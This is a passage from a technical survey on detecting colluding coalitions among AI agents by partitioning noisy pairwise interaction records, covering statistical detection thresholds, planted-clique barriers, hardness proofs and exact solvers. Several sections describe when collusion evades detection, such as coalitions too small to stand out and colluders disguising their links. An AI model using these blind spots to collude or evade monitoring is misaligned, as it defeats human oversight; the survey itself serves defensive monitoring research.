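where K is the size of the smallest group and C is a constant. They write the true partition as a table with a 1 for every pair in the same group and a 0 for every other pair. This table has a simple structure because members of a group have identical rows. The algorithm splits the observed table into a part with this structure and a part containing as few errors as possible. If the first part is a valid partition, it is provably the one with the fewest observed disagreements. Otherwise the algorithm reports failure.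 Agents who belong to no group do not invalidate the guarantee, as long as false links to them are no more common than the assumed error rate.

Under this formula, more data can compensate for noise. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.35 halves 1 − 2q from 0.6 to 0.3, so the analyst must observe four times as many pairs. Doubling the size of the smallest group cuts the required share of pairs to a quarter. Chen and colleagues also proved that when the groups are a fixed fraction of the population, no algorithm can succeed unless s(1−2q)² is at least of order 1/n, so their method is then optimal up to logarithmic factors. They could not prove a matching limit for smaller groups. They also found that treating missing pairs as disagreements gives much weaker results, which supports giving a missing pair a weight of zero.

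Monitoring gaps are seldom random, since an analyst may see everything on one platform and nothing on another. *Correlation Clustering with Noisy Partial Information* (Makarychev, Makarychev and Vijayaraghavan, 2014) lets an adversary choose which pairs the analyst observes. Each observed pair is then corrupted with probability q, and the adversary chooses the signs of the corrupted pairs. For q below 1/4, the paper's algorithm finds a partition whose disagreement is within any chosen percentage of the minimum, plus a term of order n(ln n)³.

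Recovering the groups requires further assumptions, because a coalition looks like two if no pairs are observed between its halves. Makarychev and colleagues assume that the observed pairs connect each group well, include enough pairs between groups, and are spread fairly evenly among the agents. Their guaranteed limit on the share of misplaced agents then falls with the twelfth root of the number of observations, so halving that limit takes 4,096 times as much data.

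In experiments, the algorithm did much better than this guarantee. The experiments used four equal planted groups, with q set to 0.2 and four runs at each size.

| Agents | Share of pairs observed | Average number misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | 1 |
| 400 | 19% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 15% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 13% | 0 |

Even in the smallest test, each agent had about twelve observed links within its own group, slightly more than the ten it would have in a fully observed eleven-agent coalition. The tests included no honest agents outside a group and no groups smaller than 50, so they provide little evidence about small coalitions.

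*Correlation Clustering with Random Partial Information* (Rao, Schlöter and colleagues, 2026) studies graphs whose signs already contain disagreements and whose pairs go missing at random. If the best partition of the complete graph has very few disagreements, at most a power of ln n, the paper's algorithm can identify that partition's large groups from the remaining pairs with high probability. At a constant error rate such as 0.2, the number of disagreements grows with n² and soon exceeds that limit.

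### Groups in pure noise

All these recovery guarantees assume that the groups exist. If 50 agents are all honest and q is 0.2, each of the 19,600 possible trios has three false plus signs with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so on average 157 trios look like perfect coalitions. On average, about 15 groups of four also have only positive links, and the chance that at least one group of five does is roughly one in five.

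The optimal partition will use many of these false links. Each agent has about ten of them on average, so all 50 agents can almost always be divided into 25 positively linked pairs, and the optimal partition must score at least as high as that pairing. Its groups would look convincing in a report because the search selects groups with few negative links inside them.

Larger populations contain larger chance groups. In a random graph of n agents where any two are linked with probability one half, the largest fully linked group has about 2 log₂ n members (Kunisky and Mao, 2026, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*). Schudy notes that when links appear with the much smaller probability n^(−δ), the largest such group has on the order of 1/δ members. No algorithm can reliably pick out a real coalition of that size from the chance ones, because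 nothing in the record distinguishes them.

Repeated observations help here too. Among 50 agents, taking the majority of three observations per pair reduces the expected number of false trios from 157 to 22, and taking the majority of nine reduces it to 0.15.

### Testing against a null model

Joachims and Hopcroft proposed a formal test that compares the optimal partition with a null model in which every pair has the same probability of a positive link. The test rejects the null model if the total weight of disagreements in the optimal partition is below a calculated threshold. The threshold calculation again multiplies the probability for one partition by n! to account for the search over partitions.

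This allowance is too large for small populations. If 20 per cent of links are positive and the analyst accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the threshold is negative when there are fewer than about 90 agents. The number of disagreements cannot be negative, so the test could not raise an alarm even if the agents divided perfectly into groups.

Simulation gives a more useful threshold. The analyst generates, say, 1,000 graphs from the null model, partitions each with the solver used on the real data, and raises an alarm only if the real graph's value exceeds at least 950 of the simulated values. The solver should be the same because an approximate method may fall short of the optimum by different amounts on different graphs. The null model also has to reproduce harmless patterns in the data. If some agents send far more messages than others, or many run on the same underlying model,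 then simulations that draw every pair's interactions independently from the same distribution will produce too few groups by chance, and the threshold will be too low.

An unusually high total still does not show which groups are real, since the partition may contain one true coalition and a dozen false ones. Each group needs its own test, which must allow for all the groups the search could have chosen. For 50 agents at q = 0.2, the following table gives the number of groups expected to look at least as good as a typical coalition of each size if every agent is honest. In a typical coalition, about 80 per cent of the signs are positive.

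| Coalition size | Positive pairs in a typical coalition | Possible groups of this size | Expected chance groups at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 19,600 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 8 of 10 | 2.1 million | 165 |
| 6 | 12 of 15 | 15.9 million | 16 |
| 7 | 17 of 21 | 99.9 million | 0.3 |
| 8 | 22 of 28 | 537 million | 0.02 |
| 10 | 36 of 45 | 10.3 billion | 0.0000001 |

With one sign per pair, a coalition among 50 agents needs about eight members before it stands out. Six honest agents chosen in advance would have a one in a million chance of showing 12 positive pairs, but a search through every group of six can be expected to find 16 such groups even if all 50 agents are honest. The one in a million figure applies when the analyst has an independent reason to suspect six particular agents, such as a tip-off, because no search has taken place.

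The coalition size needed for detection grows slowly with the number of agents. Among 1,200 agents, on average about 14 million other groups would match a typical ten-agent coalition by chance, compared with about 0.00001 for a typical fifteen-agent coalition.

### Groups that stand out but are hard to find

A coalition can be large enough to stand out from every chance group and still be too small for any known fast method to locate. Chen and Xu (2014), in *Statistical-Computational Tradeoffs in Planted Problems and Submatrix Localization*, mapped this gap for groups of equal size, allowing some agents to belong to no group. For sign errors, their measure of signal strength is (1−2q)²/[q(1−q)], which is 2.25 at q = 0.2 and about 0.1 at q = 0.42. For several hidden groups among 10,000 agents at q = 0.42, their results give the following rough sizes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

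| Size of each coalition | Method that can locate the coalitions |
|---|---|
| Below 10 | None |
| 10 to 320 | Maximum likelihood by exhaustive search |
| 320 to 1,000 | Convex optimisation, in polynomial time |
| Above 1,000 | Counting each agent's links and each pair's shared links |

Chen and Xu proved that no method works in the first range, whatever its running time, but only conjectured that no fast method works in the second. They also point out that detecting a group can be easier than locating it. At the same signal strength, a quick test can detect a single group of more than about 180 agents, while the fast methods they knew of needed a group of about 320 to identify its members. An overseer could therefore have good evidence of collusion somewhere in a population without being able to name the agents involved.

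The evidence for a real computational barrier comes mainly from the planted clique problem. In this problem, each pair of n agents has a link with probability one half, except that all k members of a hidden group are linked to one another. Exhaustive search can find the group once k is slightly above 2 log₂ n, the size of the largest fully linked group that arises by chance. Kunisky and Mao wrote on 21 September 2026 that no polynomial-time algorithm was known for groups smaller than order √n. For a million agents, these two limits are about 40 and 1,000.

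Kunisky and Mao reduced the computation needed to find groups whose size is a fixed fraction of √n. Their method counts small patterns of present and absent links, since a hidden group slightly changes how often each pattern occurs. For a million agents, the best running times they report come to roughly the following numbers of steps, ignoring constant factors.

| Size of the hidden group | Running time | Steps |
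|---|---|---|
| 607 | n^2.00 | 10¹² |
| 332 | n^2.37 | 10¹⁴ |
| 107 | n^3.72 | 10²² |
| 76 | n^4.20 | 10²⁵ |

Each further reduction in the group's size raises the exponent, so the computation becomes impractical well before the group shrinks to 40. Several broad families of algorithms provably fail below order √n, including certain random searches and methods based on low-degree polynomials. Nobody has proved that all fast algorithms fail. A proof that P equals NP would supply one that works, but the question was still open on 3 December 2026. On that date, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) remarked that nobody knew a significantly faster way to find a large clique than trying all the groups. A proof that P differs from NP would not show that all fast algorithms fail, because it would concern the hardest graphs, while the planted clique problem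 concerns typical random ones.

The √n barrier applies to a single hidden group when a fixed share of the other pairs have false links. *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities (II)* (2025) studies networks with so many communities that the average one has fewer than √n members. It finds that counting suitable link patterns can still recover the communities in polynomial time if the signal is above a threshold.

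For populations of about a thousand agents, the gap may hardly matter. With 1,200 agents, 2 log₂ n is about 20, and the fastest method in the table finds planted cliques of about 21 or more members. Both figures are only approximate at this size because they come from formulas for very large graphs, but they suggest that a fast algorithm can find most cliques large enough to stand out.

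## Proofs that the search is hard, and the cases that are easy

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Fast means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Most computer scientists expect that NP-hard problems have no fast method, an assumption they write as P ≠ NP.

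If the signs contained no errors, the optimal partition would be easy to find, because each coalition would be a set of agents joined by positive links. The search becomes hard when every partition has some disagreements, as in most real records.

### The reduction from Independent Set

*Optimal Coalition Structure Generation in Cooperative Graph Games* (Bachrach, Kohli and colleagues, 2013), the published version of their 2011 paper, proves the problem hard by translating another hard problem, Independent Set, into it. Independent Set is the problem of finding the largest set of points in a graph with no links between them. The translation turns each of the n points into an agent, gives each linked pair a weight below −n, and gives each unlinked pair a weight of 0. It then adds one more agent, S, with a weight of +1 to every other agent.

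Take a path of three points, X–Y–Z. The weights XY and YZ become −4, XZ is 0, and SX, SY and SZ are +1.

| Partition | Weights inside the groups | Value |
|---|---|---|
| {S,X,Y,Z} | 3 − 8 | −5 |
| {S,X,Y}, {Z} | 2 − 4 | −2 |
| {S,Y}, {X}, {Z} | 1 | 1 |
| {S,X,Z}, {Y} | 2 + 0 | 2 |

The best partition groups S with X and Z, the largest independent set of the path. The same construction works for any graph. Every positive link involves S, so only the group containing S can have a positive value. A single negative link inside that group would outweigh all n positive links, so the optimal group contains none. The agents grouped with S therefore form an independent set, and the group's value is the number of those agents. A fast method for finding the optimal partition would therefore also solve Independent Set. In a detection setting, S is an agent on good terms with every other agent, and the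 search has to find which of its contacts could all belong to one coalition.

The search is still hard without very large negative weights, as Bachrach and colleagues show by setting every original link to −1 instead. A group may now contain a few negative links and still score well, so they show how to extract an independent set of at least k/9 points from any partition worth k. *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar, 2025) avoids losing the factor of nine. Its argument is to remove one of any two companions of S joined by a negative link, and to repeat this until no such links remain. Each removal gives up one +1 and gets rid of at least one −1, so the total cannot fall. The remaining companions form an independent set at least as large as the value of the original partition. In the path, the group of all four agents is now worth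 3 − 2 = 1, and removing Y raises that to 2.

### How little a fast method can guarantee

It is hard to guarantee even a decent share of the highest value. Bachrach and colleagues proved that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a partition whose value is within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) of the optimum, for any fixed ε > 0. They also proved a much stronger limit of n^(1−ε), but this proof assumes that NP ≠ ZPP, where ZPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve without error in polynomial expected time.

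The second assumption is no longer necessary. Zuckerman showed in 2006 that even approximating the largest clique is hard if P ≠ NP, and Bullinger and colleagues use his theorem to prove the n^(1−ε) limit for partitions from P ≠ NP alone. Their proof needs only the weights −v, 0 and +1, for any fixed v ≥ 1. For 1,200 agents and ε = 0.1, the factor is about 590, though this is only a rough indication of scale because the theorem concerns large n.

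Pairing agents off does almost as well as that limit allows. A round-robin tournament schedule divides all pairs of the n agents into at most n rounds, with each agent in at most one pair per round. Each positive link belongs to one round, so the positive weights in some round add up to at least W⁺/n, where W⁺ is the sum of all positive weights. Grouping the positively linked pairs from that round and leaving every other agent alone gives a partition within a factor of n of the optimum, but its groups are too small to reveal a coalition of three or more.

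The hard graphs in these proofs contain pairs with weight 0, which cannot occur in a record with exactly one sign for every pair. Finding the exact optimum for such records is still NP-hard, but Bullinger and colleagues left open whether a fast method could come within a constant factor of it. The hard graphs reappear if an analyst adds two signs for each pair, either from two observations or from one sign per direction, because a plus and a minus cancel to give 0.

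Bullinger and colleagues also found that a much better guarantee is possible when T, the sum of all the weights in the graph, is zero or more. An earlier randomised method by Charikar and Wirth approximates a related score, the weight inside groups minus the weight between groups, to within a factor of order log n. Since the two parts add up to T, this score equals 2V(P) − T. If T is zero or more, adding it back cannot worsen the ratio, so the guarantee also holds for V(P). Detection records will seldom meet this condition, because most of the weights should be negative in a population of mostly honest agents. In the six-agent example, T is 8 − 11 = −3.

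### Trees and graphs that resemble them

The problem is easy when the nonzero weights form a tree, meaning a connected graph without cycles. Bachrach and colleagues show that the optimal partition then keeps every positive link and cuts every negative one, so its value is W⁺. The sign of the link between two neighbours is therefore enough to decide whether they belong together. Davis's theorem gives the same answer, since disagreements are unavoidable only when some cycle has exactly one negative link, and a tree has no cycles.

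The graph is a tree when, for example, one coordinating agent deals with many workers who never deal with one another. The search is then easy because the record contains so little evidence. Only one path connects any two agents, so the other signs cannot reveal a wrong one, and at a sign error rate of 0.2 the optimal partition will misplace one link in five on average. Cycles allow the signs of some pairs to correct the sign of another, but they also make the search hard.

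Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, which has treewidth 1. It is defined using overlapping sets of agents, called bags, that cover the graph and are themselves arranged in a tree. Every linked pair must share at least one bag, and the bags that contain any given agent must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest bag minus one, in the arrangement that makes that bag as small as possible.

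Voice, Polukarov and Jennings (2012), in *Coalition Structure Generation over Graphs*, give an algorithm that takes w^(w+O(1)) × n steps on a graph of n agents, given an arrangement of width w. It works inwards from the leaves of the tree of bags. For each bag, it lists every way of dividing the agents into groups and stores the best value that the agents processed so far can achieve with each division. Once an agent no longer appears in any later bag, all its links have been counted and the algorithm can drop it. A bag of ten agents has 115,975 divisions, so a graph of 1,200 agents with bags of that size would require about 10⁸ stored values, which an ordinary computer can handle. A bag of 20 has far too many divisions to store.

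This method is impractical for dense coalitions. If every pair of agents in a group has a nonzero weight, some bag must contain the whole group, so a fully observed coalition of 20 gives a treewidth of at least 19. If every pair in the population has a nonzero weight, one bag contains all the agents and the algorithm has to list every partition. The method suits sparse records, such as those of agents that each deal with a few neighbours in a supply chain.

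### A guaranteed share on planar graphs

A planar graph is one that can be drawn on paper without links crossing. Bachrach and colleagues give the example of countries that interact only with the countries they border. Such graphs are sparse. One with 1,200 agents has at most 3,594 links, or 0.5 per cent of all pairs.

The problem is still NP-complete on planar graphs. Voice and colleagues proved this by encoding 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three terms per clause can be satisfied, as a partition problem on a planar graph. The encoding uses on the order of m² agents for a formula with m clauses. They also give an exact algorithm whose running time has an exponent proportional to √n instead of n, which is much faster but still too slow for large graphs.

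Bachrach and colleagues show that a fast method can guarantee at least one eighteenth of the optimal value. The method finds 18 partitions. None of them puts a negative link inside a group, and each positive link is inside a group in at least one of them. The values of the 18 partitions therefore add up to at least W⁺, the total weight of the positive links, so the best partition is worth at least W⁺/18. This is at least one eighteenth of the optimum, because the optimum cannot exceed W⁺.

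The number 18 comes from three steps:

1. The positive links of a planar graph can be divided among three forests, which are collections of separate trees.
2. Each forest can be divided into two collections of stars by taking alternate levels of its trees. A star is a central agent with links to several others.
3. The four-colour theorem allows the agents to have one of four colours, with no two linked agents sharing a colour. The outer agents of a star all differ in colour from its centre, which leaves three colours for them. For each of these colours, group every centre with its outer agents of that colour.

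Outer agents of the same colour have no links with one another, so no group can contain a negative link or three agents who all have positive links to one another. The guarantee about value holds, but each of the 18 partitions would break up a coalition of three whose members all cooperate openly, so the method would miss the most obvious kind of coalition.

### Limits on coalition size

An analyst who has reason to think that colluding groups are small may limit the size of coalitions. With a limit of two members, the task is to find the best set of pairs, which long-established algorithms can do in polynomial time. With a limit of three, the problem is NP-hard. Fioravantes, Gahlawat and Melissinos (2025), in *Exact Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Forming Coalitions of Constrained Maximum Size*, trace this to the problem of dividing a graph into triangles, which is hard even when no point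 has more than four links. If every link has weight 1, a triangle contributes 1 per member to the partition's value, while a linked pair contributes only 1/2 per member. A partition of n agents can therefore reach a value of n only if it consists entirely of triangles.

Fioravantes and colleagues assume that weights are never negative. Other versions use negative weights to keep all the agents from being put in one group, whereas this one limits group size. It can therefore be applied to raw message counts without a baseline. However, honest agents can fill up the groups, because any positive count between two of them is a reason to put them together.

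Their main algorithm handles graphs where both the treewidth t and the size limit C are small. It works through the bags as before, but also records how many members each unfinished group already has. Its running time is (tC)^O(t) multiplied by a power of n. A small treewidth alone is probably not enough for an algorithm of this kind. Fioravantes and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard even when the parameter is tree-depth, a stricter measure because small tree-depth implies small treewidth. W[1]-hardness is the usual sign that no such algorithm exists.

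They also prove that no algorithm can be much faster than theirs if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the formula, is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a subexponential algorithm, which one of the company's Claude models found, and a version of the proof that the proof checker Lean can verify. OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier.

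The lower bound of Fioravantes and colleagues has therefore lost its premise. A much faster algorithm may exist, but the refutation itself is unlikely to provide it. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. NP-hardness is unaffected, since a subexponential running time can still grow faster than any polynomial.

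### Agents who arrive one at a time

Agents may also join a system during the analysis. Flammini, Monaco and colleagues (2021), in *On the Online Coalition Structure Generation Problem*, study methods that must assign each agent to a group when it arrives and can never move it. They measure a method by its competitive ratio, the largest possible ratio of the optimal value to the value the method achieves. The weights they consider have absolute values from 1 to some maximum W.

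With no limit on coalition size, the best ratio is about W × n. Suppose two agents, P and Q, arrive first with a weight of +1 between them. If the method separates them and no other agents arrive, it gets 0 when 1 was possible. If it groups them, the next n − 2 agents may each have weight +W with P and −W with Q. Adding any of them to the group doesn't change its value, so the method ends with a value of 1. Grouping all the newcomers with P and leaving Q alone would have been worth W(n − 2).

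Limiting coalition size helps a great deal. Flammini and colleagues prove that if no coalition can have more than α members, the best ratio is 2W(α − 1), however many agents arrive. With weights of ±1 and coalitions of at most ten, this is 18. If the analyst instead fixes the number of coalitions in advance, no method has a finite ratio.

These limits do not apply to an analyst who only wants to identify coalitions, because the analyst can search the whole record again whenever a new agent arrives. They matter to an operator who acts on each decision immediately, for example by assigning each new agent to a different server from its suspected partners.

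### Few disagreements can still mean a low value

Many approximation results are for correlation clustering, where the aim is to minimise disagreements. These results guarantee little about a partition's value, which is W⁺ minus its disagreements. Suppose W⁺ is 8 and the fewest possible disagreements is 5, so the optimal value is 3. A method guaranteed to give at most twice the minimum may return a partition with 10 disagreements, which has a value of −2. Leaving every agent on its own also meets the guarantee, with 8 disagreements and a value of 0, but finds no groups.

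Methods for complete graphs with equal weights have improved steadily. Bansal, Blum and Chawla found the first with a constant approximation factor. Charikar, Guruswami and Wirth reduced the factor to 4 and proved that if P ≠ NP, fast methods cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. Later work lowered the factor to 2.06, 1.994 and 1.485. García-Soriano and Schohn reached 1.3865 plus an arbitrarily small amount in *Approximate Dual Separation for the Cluster LP* (version dated 4 November 2026).

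Their method solves an easier version of the problem, which may use fractions of clusters, and then rounds the result to a proper partition. The easier version has one variable for every possible cluster, which is far too many to list, so the algorithm instead assigns a weight to each agent. For every possible cluster, the weights of its members must add up to no more than the disagreements it would cause. The sum of all the weights is then a lower bound on the disagreements of any partition. García-Soriano and Schohn prove that checking this condition exactly is NP-hard, but an approximate check is fast enough and accurate enough. They also show that the approach has little room for improvement, since the minimum number of disagreements in the real problem can be as much as 4/3 times the minimum in the fractional one.

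Even this factor guarantees almost nothing when most agents are honest. Suppose that 1,200 honest agents have one sign per pair at q = 0.2, which gives about 144,000 false plus signs. No group in an optimal partition has a negative value, and a counting argument shows that chance groups with at least as many plus signs as minus signs are unlikely to have more than about 40 members. Groups of that size contain at most 23,400 pairs in total, so every partition has at least 120,000 disagreements. Putting each agent in its own group gives 144,000, only 1.2 times as many. A method with a factor of 1.3865 could therefore return that partition and still meet its guarantee, even if ten of the agents were colluding.

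If the analyst maximises agreements instead, a fast method can get as close to the maximum as they like on complete graphs with equal weights. In the same example, however, putting every agent in its own group already achieves at least 96 per cent of the maximum, so a method could score that well without finding the coalition. To rule that out, the analyst would need a much more precise result, and the running time of such methods rises steeply with precision.

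### What the Unique Games proof changes

Constant-factor approximations for disagreements are possible only on complete graphs with equal weights. When weights vary freely or pairs are missing, the best long-standing guarantee is a factor of order log n, which for 1,200 agents is about 7 before multiplying by any constant. *An FPT Constant-Factor Approximation Algorithm for Correlation Clustering* (2025) recounts that the general problem is equivalent to minimum multicut. The input to multicut is a graph with positively weighted links and a list of pairs, and the aim is to separate every listed pair by removing links with the smallest total weight. This becomes correlation clustering when each listed pair is also given a very large negative weight. The optimal partition then separates all the listed pairs, and its disagreements are exactly the links it cuts.

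Until October 2026, the evidence that no fast method could approximate multicut within a constant factor depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game has variables, each with a fixed number of possible values, and constraints on pairs of variables. In each constraint, choosing a value for one variable leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies almost all the constraints from games in which no assignment satisfies more than a small share.

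An internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture, and OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026 with a formal version in Lean (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Results that were conditional on the conjecture now need only P ≠ NP. In correlation clustering, it is therefore NP-hard to approximate disagreements within any constant factor on general graphs, with or without weights.

A separate proof leads to the same conclusion without the conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a direct proof that Min-UnCut is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor. Min-UnCut asks for a division of a graph's points into two sides that leaves as few links as possible within a side. The translation into correlation clustering replaces each point u with two agents, u and u′, and gives that pair a very large negative weight. For each link between points u and v, it gives a weight of +1 to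 the pairs u, v′ and u′, v.

A division that leaves m links within a side gives a partition with 2m disagreements. One group contains the agents u from the first side and the agents v′ from the second, and the other group contains the rest. Both pairs for a link are then together if its ends are on opposite sides, and apart if they are on the same side. Conversely, any partition with D disagreements that separates each u from its u′ gives a division with at most D links within a side. An algorithm that approximates the minimum number of disagreements within a constant factor c would therefore approximate Min-UnCut, which is NP-hard, within a factor of 2c.

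The new theorem leaves open the range between constant factors and the known factor of order log n. Chawla and colleagues ruled out a slowly growing factor for multicut in 2006, but they needed a stronger conjecture, in which the share of unsatisfied constraints shrinks as the game grows. OpenAI's theorem fixes these shares in advance, so it does not settle that case. The limits on approximating the value of a partition did not depend on Unique Games, nor did the proof by Charikar, Guruswami and Wirth for complete graphs.

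*An FPT Constant-Factor Approximation Algorithm for Correlation Clustering* gives an algorithm that achieves a constant factor on general graphs, but the algorithm's running time can grow exponentially with a chosen property of the graph. This is consistent with the hardness result, which concerns methods that run in polynomial time on every graph.

### Hard cases and ordinary records

A hardness proof shows that every fast method fails on some graphs. It doesn't show how common those graphs are, and graphs of agents' interactions may not resemble the ones constructed for the proof. Although the search is NP-hard in the worst case, the semidefinite and convex methods for planted coalitions recover the true groups in polynomial time when those groups are large enough.

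Random gaps also seem to do much less harm than arbitrary ones. Rao and colleagues start from a complete graph with equal weights and delete pairs at random. They prove that if half the pairs are missing, a polynomial-time algorithm can come within a factor of order log log n of the fewest disagreements, compared with log n for arbitrary gaps. However, the algorithm in their proof also runs on the complete graph, which an analyst with real gaps in the record does not have.

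Bullinger and colleagues study random graphs in which each pair has weight +1 or a prohibitively large negative weight. In the simplest model, the sign of each pair is random, and a fast method comes within a constant factor of the optimal value with high probability, which is far better than the n^(1−ε) limit. These graphs contain no real coalitions, so the groups the method finds arose by chance. In a second model, each agent has a role, such as project manager or software engineer. Two agents with the same role can never share a team, and agents with different roles are incompatible at random. The approximation factor is constant when incompatibility is rare and of order log n when it is common.

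Typical graphs can be hard too. In the planted clique problem, which concerns random graphs, no known fast method finds hidden groups much smaller than √n. NP-hardness alone therefore doesn't show whether a particular record will be difficult. García-Soriano and Schohn's method is more informative because it gives a lower bound on the disagreements in that record. A partition that comes close to the bound is nearly optimal, however hard other graphs of the same size may be.

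The guarantees for planted coalitions assume that chance decides which pairs are corrupted, even if an adversary chooses some of the wrong signs. Real colluders can choose which of their own interactions to disguise, and they can cooperate with honest agents to create misleading positive links, like those S has with every other agent in the reduction. Neither the random models nor the worst-case proofs show how hard the resulting record would be to partition.

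## Solver tests and the number of agents that can be handled

Solver results show how many agents can be handled, but only for the kind of problem tested. Research on coalition structure generation often reports limits below 30 agents, but these apply to general coalition games, where each of the 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions may have a value unrelated to the others. A weighted graph game is defined by only n(n−1)/2 numbers, one for each pair of agents, and solvers have proved partitions of more than a hundred agents optimal in under a second.

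### Limits for general games

The standard exact method for general games is dynamic programming. It works through the coalitions from smallest to largest and compares the value of keeping each one whole with the best total from splitting it in two, using a table of results already computed for the smaller coalitions. When it reaches the coalition of all n agents, the table gives the optimal partition. The number of splits grows as 3ⁿ and the size of the table as 2ⁿ.

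*Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) presents SMART, a solver that saves time by splitting coalitions of only some sizes. With ten agents, for example, one process splits only coalitions of 2, 4, 6 and 10 members, while another splits those of 2, 8 and 10, and together they cover every partition. SMART also groups partitions by their coalition sizes and searches these groups. Adding the values of the best coalition of four and the best coalition of six gives an upper bound for all partitions into four and six, so SMART can discard that whole group if the bound is below the value of the best partition found so far.

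SMART's dynamic programming part, which determines its worst-case time, took 12 seconds for 22 agents, 205 seconds for 24 and 3,390 seconds for 27 on a server with 256 GB of memory. Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2026) later described a faster method, SEFAR, in *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*. On the same type of server, SEFAR took at most 1 second for 20 agents and 7.9 seconds for 22, the largest number tested.

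Better general solvers can handle only a few more agents. Between 22 and 27 agents, SMART's running time rose by a factor of 276, close to the factor of 243 expected from 3ⁿ growth. At that rate, 40 agents would take about 170 years, and a table with eight bytes per coalition would take up 8.8 terabytes. General solvers are still useful for small groups whose members may coordinate in ways that pairwise weights can't capture.

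### The integer program

For weighted graph games, most exact solvers start from the integer program of Grötschel and Wakabayashi. Each pair of agents has a variable x(i,j), which is 1 if the two share a group and 0 if they do not. The solver maximises

Σ w(i,j) x(i,j), over all pairs,

subject to three transitivity constraints for every triple i, j, k:

x(i,j) + x(j,k) − x(i,k) ≤ 1

x(i,j) + x(i,k) − x(j,k) ≤ 1

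x(i,k) + x(j,k) − x(i,j) ≤ 1.

The first constraint means that if i is in the same group as j, and j is in the same group as k, then i must be in the same group as k. The other two apply the same rule to the other orderings of i, j and k. Any choice of 0s and 1s that satisfies all the constraints defines a partition.

| Agents | Variables | Transitivity constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 60 |
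| 33 | 528 | 16,368 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 485,100 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 498,501,000 |
| 1,200 | 719,400 | 861,841,200 |

Many of these constraints are unnecessary. *On the redundancy of transitivity constraints in the clique partitioning problem* (Sukegawa, 2026) proves that the solver can omit the first constraint whenever w(i,j) + w(j,k) is negative, and the same rule applies to the other two. The constraint prevents a solution from counting the links ij and jk without also counting ik. If the weights of ij and jk have a negative sum, counting both links would not normally raise the total, and the proof rules out indirect gains through other agents.

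If every weight is +1 or −1, subtracting a tiny amount from each also removes the constraints where the sum is exactly zero, leaving only those with two positive links. In a population where 20 per cent of pairs are positive at random, 4 per cent of the constraints remain, or about 19,000 for 100 agents and 20 million for 1,000. The reduction is therefore large for records with mostly honest agents, but the program for 1,000 agents is still very large.

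### How a solver proves that a partition is optimal

Suppose agent H has a weight of +1 with each of P, Q and R, and P, Q and R have weights of −1 with one another. A solver can prove the best value as follows.

1. **Find a partition.** Grouping H with P and leaving Q and R alone gives a value of 1. The optimum is therefore at least 1.
2. **Calculate an upper bound.** The solver lets each variable take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that it can solve quickly. The best solution sets HP, HQ and HR to ½ and the other pairs to 0, for a total of 1.5. No partition can be worth more than this.
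3. **Branch.** The solver considers two cases. If H and P are together, the constraints require x(H,Q) ≤ x(P,Q) and x(H,R) ≤ x(P,R), so adding Q or R gains nothing and the bound falls to 1. If H and P are apart, the constraint on H, Q and R again limits the total to 1. The partition from step 1 already achieves this, so it is optimal.

An added constraint, or cut, can make the branching unnecessary. For any real partition,

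x(H,P) + x(H,Q) + x(H,R) − x(P,Q) − x(P,R) − x(Q,R) ≤ 1.

The left side is 1 if H is with one of the others, 2 − 1 = 1 if H is with two, and 3 − 3 = 0 if all four are together. The solution made of halves gives 1.5, so the cut excludes it and lowers the bound to 1 at once.

On larger records, each case may need further branching, and the number of cases can double at every level. The solver discards a case once its upper bound is no higher than the value of the best partition found so far. If the solver stops early, it can report the optimality gap, which is the upper bound minus the value found, divided by the upper bound. A gap of 5 per cent guarantees that the partition found has at least 95 per cent of the optimal value.

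### Bounds from overlapping cycles

Cycles with exactly one negative link give a lower bound on the disagreements, but counting only cycles that share no link often makes the bound too low. *Subnetwork Constraints for Tighter Upper Bounds and Exact Solution of the Clique Partitioning Problem* (Belyi, Sobolevsky and colleagues, 2021) improves the bound by letting cycles overlap. A linear program sets a multiplier for each cycle so that together the cycles use no more than the full weight of any link.

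The four-point counterexample of Gottstein and colleagues shows the benefit of counting cycles fractionally. Separate cycles give a bound of only 1. If each of the four triangles counts as one half, every link's weight is fully used, because each link is in two triangles. The bound is then 4 × ½ = 2, which is the true minimum.

On a laptop, Belyi and colleagues' method solved each of ten real similarity networks, of 30 to 158 nodes, in less than a second. A fast heuristic called Combo had already found the optimal partition of every network, so the method only had to prove that these partitions were optimal. Nine of the ten networks required no branching. The commercial solver CPLEX took 42 seconds on one of the 158-node networks.

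Graphs with random weights were much harder to solve. With 23 agents, the largest size tested, the method took an average of 18 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for CPLEX. Combo's partitions averaged 99.3 per cent of the optimal value, but the initial upper bound was 21 per cent too high. Most of the time therefore went into proving that no better partition existed.

### The Troika tests

*Troika algorithm* (Aref and Ng, 2025) combines Combo's partitions with two upper bounds, one from the linear program and one from the method of Belyi and colleagues. Troika branches on three agents at a time. In one branch all three are in the same group, and in the other at most one pair is, because if two of the pairs are together, the third must be too.

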